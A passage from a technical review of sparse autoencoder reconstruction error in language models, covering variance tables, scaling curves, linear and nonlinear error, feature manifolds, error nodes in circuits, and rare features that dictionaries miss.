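| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 16,384 | 61 | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 21 | 15.4% | 33.5% |
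| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 22 | 65,536 | 62 | 17.1% | 23.2% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 131,072 | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-2, layer 8 | 131,072 | 32 | 14.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen Scope, without massive activations | Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 18 | 65,536 | 50 | 32.9% | 33.7% |

All of these figures come from Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The Gemma and Llama tests leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The OpenAI figures use activations rescaled to the same length, which prevents a few huge ones from dominating the average.

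At layer 13 of Gemma-3-1B, quadrupling the number of latents reduced the unexplained variance by about one percentage point, while raising L0 from 21 to 60 reduced it by four. Unexplained variance is therefore of little use for comparing two dictionaries unless their L0 is similar. Even the best of these dictionaries leaves about a tenth of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, and several leave a quarter to a third.

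The Qwen row depends heavily on which tokens are included. Qwen Scope's training data excluded activations of extreme size. Delisle and Tan approximated this by excluding 0.82% of the test tokens, which gave the 32.9% in the table. Including those tokens lowers total FVU to 22.5%, so the dictionary seems better. But FVU outside PC1 rises to 2,077%, about 21 times the error from predicting the mean, because the dictionary was never trained on such activations.

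Text length can have a similar effect. Delisle and Tan tested one released dictionary for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32. Its total FVU was 2.4% on passages of 128 tokens, 6.3% on passages of 512 and 11.9% on passages of 2,049. Massive activations occur mainly near the start of a text, so they make up a smaller share of the variance in longer passages. Outside PC1, the dictionary left 19.4%, 18.9% and 17.8% of the variance unexplained at those three lengths.

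## What the unexplained variance is made of

Larger dictionaries leave less variance unexplained, but the gains run out. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries with up to 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. The curve that they fitted to the results has the form

FVU = A(k) × n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

where n is the number of latents and k is the number active on each token. The first term is a power law, which shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The second term does not depend on n, so it is the share of the variance that would remain with any number of latents. The fitted constants give B(k) = 0.267 × k^(−0.085).

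With k = 128 and a million latents, unexplained variance on the curve is about 28%, with 10 percentage points from the power law and 18 from the constant. With sixteen million latents, the power-law part falls to 5.5 points and the constant stays at 18, for a total of about 23%. Doubling k lowers the constant by about 6% of its value. The curve applies only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

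Gao and colleagues were not sure there should be a constant. They guessed that activations contain some other structure besides sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. A control experiment on artificial Gaussian noise makes this plausible. Shi and colleagues report that error scales with dictionary size with an exponent of roughly −0.04 for the noise and −0.26 for activations from GPT-2, so a tenfold larger dictionary reduces the error by about 9% on noise and 45% on real activations. Noise therefore produces a term that falls too slowly for anyone to distinguish it from a true constant.

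Engels and colleagues found a similar curve for layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries with about 60 latents active per token:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

This gives an unexplained variance of 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for about a million, and 18.6% for an infinite number. The last figure is an extrapolation for one training method, so other methods might leave a different share unexplained. Still, it suggests that adding latents will not be enough to explain all the variance.

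### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error vector e = x − x̂ they could predict from the activation x. If the error were random, they could predict none of it. They used released dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each, which are easier for dictionaries to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit the regressions and 97,000 to test them.

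They made three calculations for each dictionary:

1. Predict the size of the error. Find the vector a and constant c that bring a·x + c as close as possible to ‖e‖².
2. Predict the error itself. Find the matrix M and constant vector m that bring Mx + m as close as possible to e. The prediction is the linear error, and what is left, e − Mx − m, is the nonlinear error.
3. Divide the average squared length of the nonlinear error by the total variance of the activations. This is the nonlinear FVU.

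Engels and colleagues report that the first regression predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in ‖e‖², though it was less accurate in the first few layers and the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the length of the activation vector, generally did much worse, but in the first few layers the token's identity predicted ‖e‖² better than the whole activation did.

The second regression predicted between 15% and 72% of the error vector, depending on the dictionary. The share fell as dictionaries became larger or used more latents per token. The paper summarizes this as "about half". Engels and colleagues scored each coordinate of the error separately and averaged the scores, and Shi and colleagues point out that this average can differ from the share of total variance explained. For example, if one coordinate had a variance of 99 and a score of 20%, and another had a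 variance of 1 and a score of 80%, the average score would be 50%, but the regression would explain only 20.6% of the total variance.

One possible explanation for the linear error is shrinkage. Reconstructions from these Gemma dictionaries are about 10% shorter than the activations, and a linear map could correct this by predicting an error proportional to the activation x. The predicted error would then have a cosine similarity near 1 with x. The measured similarity was around 0.5, so shrinkage explains at most part of the linear error.

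### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, so the improvement came from the linear part. They used this pattern to divide the unexplained variance into three components.

The Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,384 latents, for example, leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained. Linear and nonlinear error each account for about 15.5 percentage points of this. The fitted curve implies that larger dictionaries would eventually remove 12.5 points, which Engels and colleagues attribute to absent features. About 18.5 points would remain however large the dictionary became, made up of about 15.5 points of nonlinear error and 3 points of linear error.

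The same pattern held for individual tokens. Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error hardly changed.

This division assumes that both the fitted curve and the flat line for nonlinear error continue beyond the largest dictionary tested. In four other layers, nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were too few dictionaries to be sure. Attributing the variance that disappears when latents are added to "absent features" is also an interpretation, since new latents can reduce the error by describing an existing feature more finely.

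### How different are the two parts?

Engels and colleagues suspected that linear error consists largely of features that have no latent, and that nonlinear error comes mostly from the autoencoder's mistakes. They ran several tests to see whether the two kinds of error differ.

One test measures how well a linear regression can predict a vector's squared length from the vector itself. Suppose that a vector v is a sum of features at right angles, and that each feature i is either absent or adds a fixed length sᵢ in direction dᵢ. If a is the sum of all the sᵢdᵢ, then a·v is the sum of sᵢ² over the features present, which equals ‖v‖². A linear regression can therefore predict the squared length of such a vector perfectly. Across 329 dictionaries, regression predicted the squared length of the whole activation almost perfectly, but it predicted the nonlinear error's squared length notably less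 well than the linear error's.

A low score here is weak evidence against features, because real features also vary in strength. If a vector consisted entirely of rare features at right angles, with exponentially distributed strengths, the best regression would still predict only 75% of the variation in its squared length.

Engels and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from the 16,384-latent dictionary, using about 100 million tokens. The autoencoder for the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59%. A language model then described 1,000 latents from each new autoencoder and used each description to guess where the latent would be active. Its guesses were about five percentage points better for the latents from the linear error.

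Both differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but they are small. A dictionary still explained 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, and its latents were only slightly harder to describe. A sparse autoencoder should have done much worse if that error had no structure. But the result doesn't show that the new latents correspond to features in the network, because an autoencoder's mistakes can also have regular patterns.

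Both parts of the error worsen the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so this effect does not clearly distinguish them, though the linear part may do slightly more damage for its size.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" also tests whether replacing the encoder reduces the nonlinear error. The replacement, gradient pursuit, keeps the learned directions and the number of active latents but chooses which latents are active for each token step by step. This reduced the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 3% to 5% and left nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. Poor choices by the original encoder are therefore probably not the main source of nonlinear error. Inaccurate directions or the limit on the number of active latents could still be sources, because gradient pursuit kept both.

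### Missing features can look nonlinear

A linear map can recover missing features only if it can separate them from those already in the dictionary. Features in superposition overlap, so the map may fail even if every feature is just a direction.

Suppose that an activation is the sum of a part the dictionary reproduces perfectly and a part it misses completely. The missing part holds a share f of the variance, the two parts are uncorrelated, and both are spread over the available directions in the same way. The best linear prediction of the missing part is then simply f times x. It explains only a share f of the missing variance, so

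nonlinear FVU = f(1 − f)

With f = 0.31, as for the 16,384-latent dictionary, nonlinear FVU would be about 21%. More than two thirds of the error would therefore count as nonlinear, even though all of it consists of missing features and the example includes no noise, curvature or autoencoder mistakes.

Engels and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiment with artificial activations, which they built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 features present at a time. They deleted some of the features to imitate an incomplete dictionary. The unexplained variance followed a parabola, highest in the middle of the range like f(1 − f), although they had expected the linear map to make up for the deletions.

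Another version of the experiment worked. It used reconstructions from a real dictionary as the artificial activations, so the deleted features were arranged like those that autoencoders learn. Noise added to these activations showed up as persistent linear error (correlation 0.98), and noise added to their reconstructions showed up as nonlinear error (correlation 0.90).

The inference from "not linearly predictable" to "not made of features" is therefore sound if the missing features lie mostly in directions of their own, but it fails if they overlap heavily with the features already found. Real errors are more predictable than in the f(1 − f) example, which suggests that the missing features fall somewhere between these two cases. Engels and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that when the missing features do not have a separate subspace, the nonlinear share is only an upper bound on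 the autoencoder's own contribution.

How little nonlinear FVU changes as the dictionary grows is better evidence for their view than how large it is. In the f(1 − f) example, enlarging the dictionary until total FVU fell from 31% to 22% would reduce nonlinear FVU from 21% to 17%. A nearly constant nonlinear FVU does not fit that drop, but the difference is not decisive because there are few dictionaries and only some layers show it.

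### Half the nonlinear error is predictable from the reconstruction

Engels and colleagues could predict 50% of the nonlinear error from the autoencoder's output x̂, even though by construction no linear map can predict it from x. This sounds like a discovery about the error, but much of it follows from the definition. Leaving out constants, the nonlinear error is

ν = x − x̂ − Mx

and rearranging this gives x̂ = (x − Mx) − ν. The reconstruction always contains the nonlinear error with its sign reversed. If x − Mx and ν vary equally in some direction, x̂ will predict half the variance of ν in that direction, whatever ν is made of. Anyone who has both x and x̂ can calculate ν exactly.

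Engels and colleagues warn that the 50% may mislead for this reason. Their predictions from earlier parts of the network are more informative, because those parts don't contain ν by definition. Reconstructions of the previous layer's activation and of the outputs added since each predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, so at least a little of that error reflects something other dictionaries had picked up.

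### Five explanations and what each predicts

The regressions rule out an error unrelated to the activation, but several explanations remain possible. The table shows what we would expect to see under each.

| Source of the error | Effect of more latents at the same L0 | Linear or nonlinear? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features without a latent | Error falls as the features gain latents | Linear if the features have directions of their own, partly nonlinear if they overlap with others |
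| Dense features, present on most tokens, or features that need several latents at once | Little change, but a higher L0 helps | Mostly linear |
| Curved features | Error falls slowly as latents cover the curve more finely | Mostly nonlinear |
| Unstructured noise in the activations | Very little change | Mostly linear |
| Mistakes by the autoencoder | Little change, but a different design may help | Mostly nonlinear, except for uniform shrinkage |

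If the constant came from noise in the activations, as Gao and colleagues suggested, it should therefore be mainly linear error. In the Gemma example, however, linear error makes up only about 3 of the 18.5 points that never go away. A network also computes its activations from the text without randomness, so "noise" here can only mean variation with no pattern that a dictionary could exploit.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) provides direct evidence that some sparse features have no latent. It describes dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B trained on clinical text. On that text, they left smaller errors than Google's general-purpose dictionaries, and a linear map could predict less of the remaining error. Both results would be expected if the general-purpose dictionaries had no latents for many medical concepts and those concepts made up much of the linearly predictable error.

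A dense feature that is present on every token permanently takes up one of the 60 or so places for active latents, so the limit on active latents discourages a sparse autoencoder from learning it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that the dense latents that dictionaries do learn tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and that they track properties such as position in the text and parts of speech. When the researchers removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, few new dense latents appeared, which shows that dense latents reflect something in the network and not an accident of training. This evidence covers only the dense latents that dictionaries found, and it is harder to know how much dense structure is left in the error.

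The best new evidence of mistakes by the autoencoder concerns the rule that selects active latents. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK dictionaries for small Pythia models, most of which keep 16 of 32,768 latents on each token. A latent ranked 17th gets the value zero, however close it comes to the cutoff. Li set one latent at one layer to zero and recorded how the dictionary at the next layer responded:

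- The set of selected latents changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of dictionaries.
- Where the set changed, latents that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in latent values.
- The value of such a latent typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as the score that the encoder had given it.

In a pair of dictionaries that keep every positive score, latents switching on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. When Li decoded the latents that switched on or off, they produced a larger change than the one in the model's activation. Because the activation x always equals the reconstruction x̂ plus the error e, the error has to move the opposite way to cancel the excess. Part of the error is therefore a by-product of the cutoff, and this part is nonlinear because a small change in x can make x̂ jump.

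This also helps explain why gradient pursuit reduced the nonlinear error so little. It chooses latents more carefully, but it still keeps a fixed number and drops the rest.

### Curved features

Some features take up more than one dimension. Joshua Engels and others found that language models can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle, which takes two. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold, and a sparse autoencoder can represent it in two ways. It can learn a few directions that span the space and use several at once, or it can tile the shape by placing many latents around it and using one or two nearby ones at a time.

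If a dictionary can use only one latent at a time to reconstruct points on a circle, eight evenly spaced latents leave about 5% of the squared length unexplained, and 24 leave about 0.6%. Making the spacing three times finer cuts the error to about a ninth, but on a six-dimensional surface this would take about 3⁶, or 729, times as many latents. Larger dictionaries can therefore keep reducing the error due to curvature, as Shi and colleagues also point out, but the improvement can be so slow that the error looks impossible to remove.

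In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) compared 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, with the shape of the activations at each layer. Layers whose activations were more curved and had a higher local dimension benefited less from larger dictionaries. A statistical model using these two properties predicted the benefit in held-out blocks of layers, with an R² of 0.83 in one language model and 0.96 in the other. No formula based on layer depth did as well.

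Curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real layers, so Zaher and colleagues also made 150 artificial surfaces on which the two varied independently. Across most of these surfaces, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with dictionary size, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in the error left by the largest dictionary, and dimension alone explained 23%. Autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

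These experiments show that curvature can produce a remainder like the one in the scaling curves. It is less certain that curvature does so in language models. Only six Gemma layers had enough dictionary sizes to fit a constant, and although the constants were higher in the more curved layers, those layers also had more dimensions. Zaher and colleagues do not claim that the remainder would persist in an infinitely large dictionary.

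Tiling would also affect how many features a dictionary finds. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating latents. Their model has two assumptions:

- The i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)).
- Giving a feature n latents reduces its error in proportion to n^(−β).

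If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller, it is worth adding more latents to common manifolds before giving rare features any, so the number of features found grows only as the number of latents to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features because nearly all the other latents went to a single common manifold.

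Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are in this regime, but their evidence mostly suggests they aren't. Autoencoders tiled hollow spheres with thousands of latents. When the feature varied in strength as well as position, which is probably more realistic, the autoencoders stopped at about two latents per dimension. Tiling should also produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but Gemma Scope has few of these.

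The frequencies of latents in Gemma Scope suggest the same conclusion. They fall roughly as rank raised to a power between −0.57 and −0.74. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as an α of 0.5 to 0.7, but in their model the power is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put the dictionaries outside the harmful regime. This evidence is weak because latents may not match features one to one.

### What the errors do in a circuit

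Researchers who trace a computation through a network usually treat each latent as a node in a graph and add a node for the error at each layer, so that the graph still reproduces the original model. Shi and colleagues describe two studies in which these error nodes were important. In one, on subject-verb agreement, removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. In the other, from Anthropic, 39% of the weighted influence between input and output passed through error nodes, even with a newer kind of dictionary that spans several layers. With separate dictionaries for each layer, the figure was 63%. Some of the improvement may come from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer chances to pass through an error node.

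Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, studied what the error nodes contribute. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls", not "assistants". They scored the model's preference for the right verb form on a scale where the intact model gets 1 and the model with every node set to its average value gets 0. Of 50,538 prompts, they used only the 16,433 on which the model was confident of the right answer.

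Replacing the errors at the last word with their averages, in all but the last two layers, lowered the score to 0.13. Restoring the original values of about 25 latents in each of layers 18 and 19, while keeping the errors replaced, raised it to around 0.8. The earlier errors therefore mattered largely because the model uses them to compute features that the dictionaries capture a few layers later.

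Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues also took errors from a prompt with the opposite grammatical number and inserted them into the original prompt. This moved the model towards the other verb form, so the errors must contain some information about the subject of the sentence. Without this test, the earlier result could have been an artefact, because replacing many errors at once might have pushed the activations so far from normal that later layers stopped working properly.

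The form of that information is unclear. The errors may contain ordinary features that the dictionaries missed, but then about a dozen dictionaries in a row must have missed them, although agreement is a very common task. Kutsyk thinks it more likely that the model builds some features up over several layers, so each layer's dictionary receives only an unfinished piece. A reader of the study suggested that the errors may instead contain features that are small in magnitude and spread over several dimensions. Learning these would do little to reduce an autoencoder's error, and each would take up several latents.

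Hua also used simple classifiers to try to read information from the error vectors, such as whether a statement about a city was true. At first, the classifiers did better on the errors than on the full activations, as if the errors held a cleaner version of the information. But when the classifiers were fitted with a better method, the full activations gave the best results.

This study did not separate the linear error from the nonlinear error. Restoring each part on its own would directly test the division by Engels and colleagues. If the linear part alone brought back the correct verb, missing features would be the likely explanation. If the nonlinear part alone did, either the model was relying on features that a linear map can't isolate, or restoring that part merely corrected the autoencoder's mistakes. Inserting nonlinear errors from the opposite prompt could help distinguish these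 two explanations, although the autoencoder's mistakes also depend on the prompt.

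## Features too rare for the dictionary to hold

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested that most features may be too rare for a dictionary to resolve. He had in mind details like the location of one coffee shop, which affects hardly any sentences. Subject-verb agreement, by contrast, affects nearly every sentence, so a dictionary that lacks part of it makes errors on a great many tokens.

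In Olah's example, a dictionary of about 13 million features had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets intersect. He estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, there are at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary held, or more than a billion. He made the same argument about people, because Claude could identify him but the dictionary was not close to having a latent for him. Memorised passages might also have features, which could be very numerous and almost never active.

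The factor of a hundred is a guess based on one city, and many latents (one for closing brackets in Python, say) have no obvious subdivisions. The argument also assumes that Claude has a feature for each shop it has information about. But a layer could have room for all these features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) covers features that are directions, that a linear readout can recover, and of which only a few are active at once. A layer can represent exponentially many of these, so a few thousand dimensions could in principle hold billions. This does not show that training produces that many.

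### Searching for boroughs and chemical elements

Two months before Olah's note, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had tested how many concepts their dictionaries covered. They worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers and which is now several generations old. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they used a three-step search:

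1. Give the model a short prompt that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which latents are active on the last token.
2. Take the five most active latents and ask Sonnet to explain what each one responds to.
3. Ask a person whether any explanation specifically picks out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing.

An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists would barely pass if it said "especially" Feynman, but would fail if it mentioned him only as an example.

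Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the search of the largest dictionary found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, leaving about 13 without one. The true share could be higher, because the search would overlook a latent that ranked below fifth. It could also be lower, because the search counted a latent for just part of a borough as a success.

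Templeton and colleagues then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four families: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text like the dictionaries' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely did not. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts, and the cutoff was similar in all four families.

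In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of inclusion if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The dictionaries had about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 12 million alive latents, so the largest had a 50% chance of including a concept that occurs slightly less than once in 12 million tokens.

Michaud and colleagues offer an explanation for why the cutoff depends on the number of latents. If every feature is a single direction with the same strength, giving a latent to a feature that occurs on a share p of tokens reduces the training loss by p(1 − λ), where λ is the sparsity penalty for using the latent. N latents therefore reduce the loss most by covering the N most common features, so the cutoff is the frequency of the N-th. In many collections, including the words of a language, the n-th most common item is about 1/n times as frequent as the first,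 a pattern called Zipf's law. If concepts follow it too, as Templeton and colleagues speculate, the cutoff is inversely proportional to N. This doesn't explain why the constant of proportionality is close to one.

The definition of a dead latent may affect the constant. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that is active once every 12 million tokens on average has a 43% chance of being inactive throughout such a sample. Some of the 65% of latents counted as dead in the largest dictionary may therefore have worked but responded to something very rare.

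A more serious problem is that the dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own. A concept rare in one is rare in the other, so Sonnet itself may have no feature for some of the obscure elements and vegetables. The boroughs are better evidence of a gap in the dictionary because Sonnet had demonstrably learned about them.

### The cost of a billion latents

By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If a feature has to appear some fixed number of times in the training data before the dictionary learns it, the amount of data also has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so a hundred times as many latents would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

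Even this may be too optimistic, because some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent concepts that the smaller one already had. The smallest Sonnet dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Other latents, such as a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They expected that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing than training the model had. Olah thought that features below some frequency may be impossible to find without a far more efficient method, and he left open whether one might exist.

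### What one rare concept adds to explained variance

Explained variance is almost useless for detecting gaps of this kind. Suppose that a concept is active on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variance on that token. A dictionary that gains a perfect latent for it explains an extra

0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.0000001

of the total, or one ten-millionth. If the dictionary left 20% of the variance unexplained before, it now leaves 19.99999%.

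That change is too small to detect by comparing two dictionaries' scores. If the unexplained share averages 20% and typically varies by 10 percentage points from token to token, measuring the average to within one ten-millionth takes about a trillion tokens. Engels and colleagues tested their regressions on 97,000 activations, which would probably not include the concept.

Many rare concepts together can still account for a lot of variance. The table shows how many concepts of each frequency would make up an unexplained share of 20%, under the same assumptions as the example.

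| The concept occurs once in | Explained variance it adds | Concepts needed to make up 20% | Alive latents needed for an even chance of inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.001% | 20,000 | About 10,000 |
| 1 million tokens | 0.00001% | 2 million | About 1 million |
| 1 billion tokens | 0.00000001% | 2 billion | About 1 billion |

Unexplained variance limits how many features of a given frequency and strength a dictionary can be missing. It doesn't limit the total, because even a small amount of unexplained variance could contain any number of features if they are rare enough. Similarly, a sample of cells puts no upper limit on the number of unseen cell types.

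### Entries as well as data

Neither Templeton and colleagues nor the atlas builders compare the detection limits of dictionaries and atlases, but they can be compared roughly. If an atlas needs k cells to form a cluster, a cell type must make up about k/n of the n cells sampled to be detected, and this limit keeps falling as n grows.

A similar condition applies to dictionaries. If a feature must appear m times in training to be learned, and training uses T tokens, the feature has to occur on at least m/T of them. It also has to compete for one of N alive latents, which requires a frequency of about 1/N. The detection limit is the larger of these two frequencies.

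The largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had 131,072 latents and was trained on about 8 billion vectors. If a dictionary needs 1,000 occurrences to learn a feature, that is enough data for features that occur once in 8 million tokens. Under the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, however, the number of latents would limit the dictionary to features about 60 times as common, so more data would not have helped much. An atlas doesn't have this limit, because its clustering procedure can add clusters as cells accumulate.

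Because the reconstruction error is squared, a feature that is twice as strong can justify a latent at a quarter of the frequency. Unusually large cells give a cell type no similar advantage, except that they may yield more RNA and so pass quality control more easily.

Having too little data can also keep a feature out of the dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with human labels for photographs of birds. One label is for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have. The latent that best matched this label retrieved four images, none of them showing purple underparts. The paper's explanation is that there were too few examples for the autoencoder to learn a dedicated latent.

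Dictionaries also learn rare features slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average training update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. A feature that occurs on one token in a million therefore receives an average update a thousandth the size of that for a feature on one token in a thousand. The paper's method divides out this factor, and the paper reports that this improves learning of rare features in artificial data. The test used 16,384 true features and a dictionary with 16,384 latents, enough for every feature to have its own. In a real model with far more features than the dictionary has latents, features would still compete for latents even if the rare ones were learned faster.

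*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that reconstruction can converge with much less data than large projects now use, but that separate training runs may not find the same features.

### Missing, or expressed by several latents?

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Together they specify New York City. A dictionary with 12 million latents has about 72 trillion possible pairs, so it could in principle express far more concepts than it has entries.

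Claude itself could also represent a particular coffee shop as a combination of more general features. The shop would then have no feature of its own for a dictionary to miss, and Olah's factor of a hundred would be too high. But "coffee shop" plus a neighbourhood fits dozens of businesses, so the combination would need to include something else that identifies the right one.

Some evidence suggests that several latents can share one concept. In the same July 2024 collection as Olah's note, other Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for relevance to four concepts, then checked whether each concept's latent was active on the relevant passages. The latents did not fully match the concepts. The researchers found some evidence that several latents jointly cover broad topics, but were unsure whether this explained all the gaps. The passages contained too few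 examples of the rarest concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, to test it. In the bird photographs, too, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did.

Linear classifiers can help distinguish a concept that several latents express together from one that the dictionary has lost. Researchers would collect passages with and without the concept, train one classifier on the original activations and another on the reconstructions, and compare the two on new passages. If they do equally well, the reconstructions contain the information, even if no single latent does. If the classifier trained on reconstructions does worse, the dictionary has discarded some of the information.

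Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, ran this test in 2025 on dictionaries for a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The concept was harmful intent in a user's request. They used 4,046 prompts for training and another 3,850 from different sources for testing, with new ways of disguising harmful requests and of making harmless ones look harmful. The results were mixed:

- A classifier on the full activation was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt.
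- A classifier on a single latent could not even fit the training prompts.
- A classifier on about 20 latents fitted the training prompts and worked on similar ones, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds.
- A classifier on the whole reconstruction also did significantly worse than one on the activation when the prompts were of a new kind.

Several latents therefore expressed part of the concept, and the reconstruction lost another part. The dictionary would have looked worse than it was if judged by a count of dedicated latents, and better if tested only on familiar prompts.

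The test can't show whether the model has a separate feature for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues point out that their classifier may have combined many concepts, in which case there was no single feature for the dictionary to learn. Any error of that size might also make a classifier worse. A useful control would be to add random error of the same size to the activations and check whether the classifier's performance drops as much.

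Researchers could test the dictionary by replacing the model's activations with reconstructions and asking about streets in a London borough that has no latent. If the model still answered correctly, other latents would be supplying the information. If it failed on that borough but still answered correctly about boroughs with latents, the dictionary would probably be missing information specific to that borough.

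### Training on chosen text

If a concept is too rare in general text, researchers can train a dictionary on text where it is common, much as biologists sort cells to collect more of a rare type. Suppose a disease comes up once in 10 million tokens of a corpus, and all its mentions are in medical text, which makes up 1% of the corpus. In the medical text alone, the disease comes up once in 100,000 tokens. Under the Sonnet rule, a dictionary trained on that text would need about 100,000 alive latents, instead of 10 million, to have an even chance of including the disease.

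Anthropic tried this in September 2024 after finding that its 34-million-latent dictionary had few latents for one specialised, hazardous topic. Adding synthetic text about the topic to the dictionary's training data produced more specific latents. The language model stayed the same, so a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training data matters, whatever effect its frequency in the model's training data had. This helps resolve the ambiguity in the four concept families.

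Some of the new latents may still represent combinations. Training penalizes an autoencoder for every active latent, so if two features often occur together in the chosen text, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by giving the pair its own latent. A specific latent that appears after such training may therefore reflect the choice of text rather than a separate feature in the model.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* trained clinical dictionaries on layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models. The input text was about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from entrance exams, totaling roughly 50 million tokens. The dictionaries had between 16,384 and about a million latents. On medical text, they explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Google's general-purpose dictionaries at every L0 tested.

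The specialised dictionaries' latents also looked more medical. They included latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations, and the hair cells of the inner ear, while those from a general-purpose dictionary on the same text included the word "often", forms of the verb "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

The paper's evidence doesn't support its conclusion that domain-specific dictionaries of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. A concept that is rare within medicine would add as little to explained variance on medical text as a rare concept adds on general text. The interpretability tests also excluded any latent with fewer than 250 examples. The main constraint may now be training data rather than dictionary size. A concept that occurs once per million tokens appears about 49 times in 49 million training tokens, which may be too few to learn it even with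 a million latents available.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, kept the general dictionary and trained a small second one to predict its error vector e on specialised text. They added the two outputs to get the final reconstruction. Each supplement had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens. The table shows the results for a Qwen-2.5-7B dictionary that, on its own, explained 71.9% of the variance on general text.

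| Specialised text | Explained variance there, before | Explained variance there, after | Explained variance on general text, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 71.9% |

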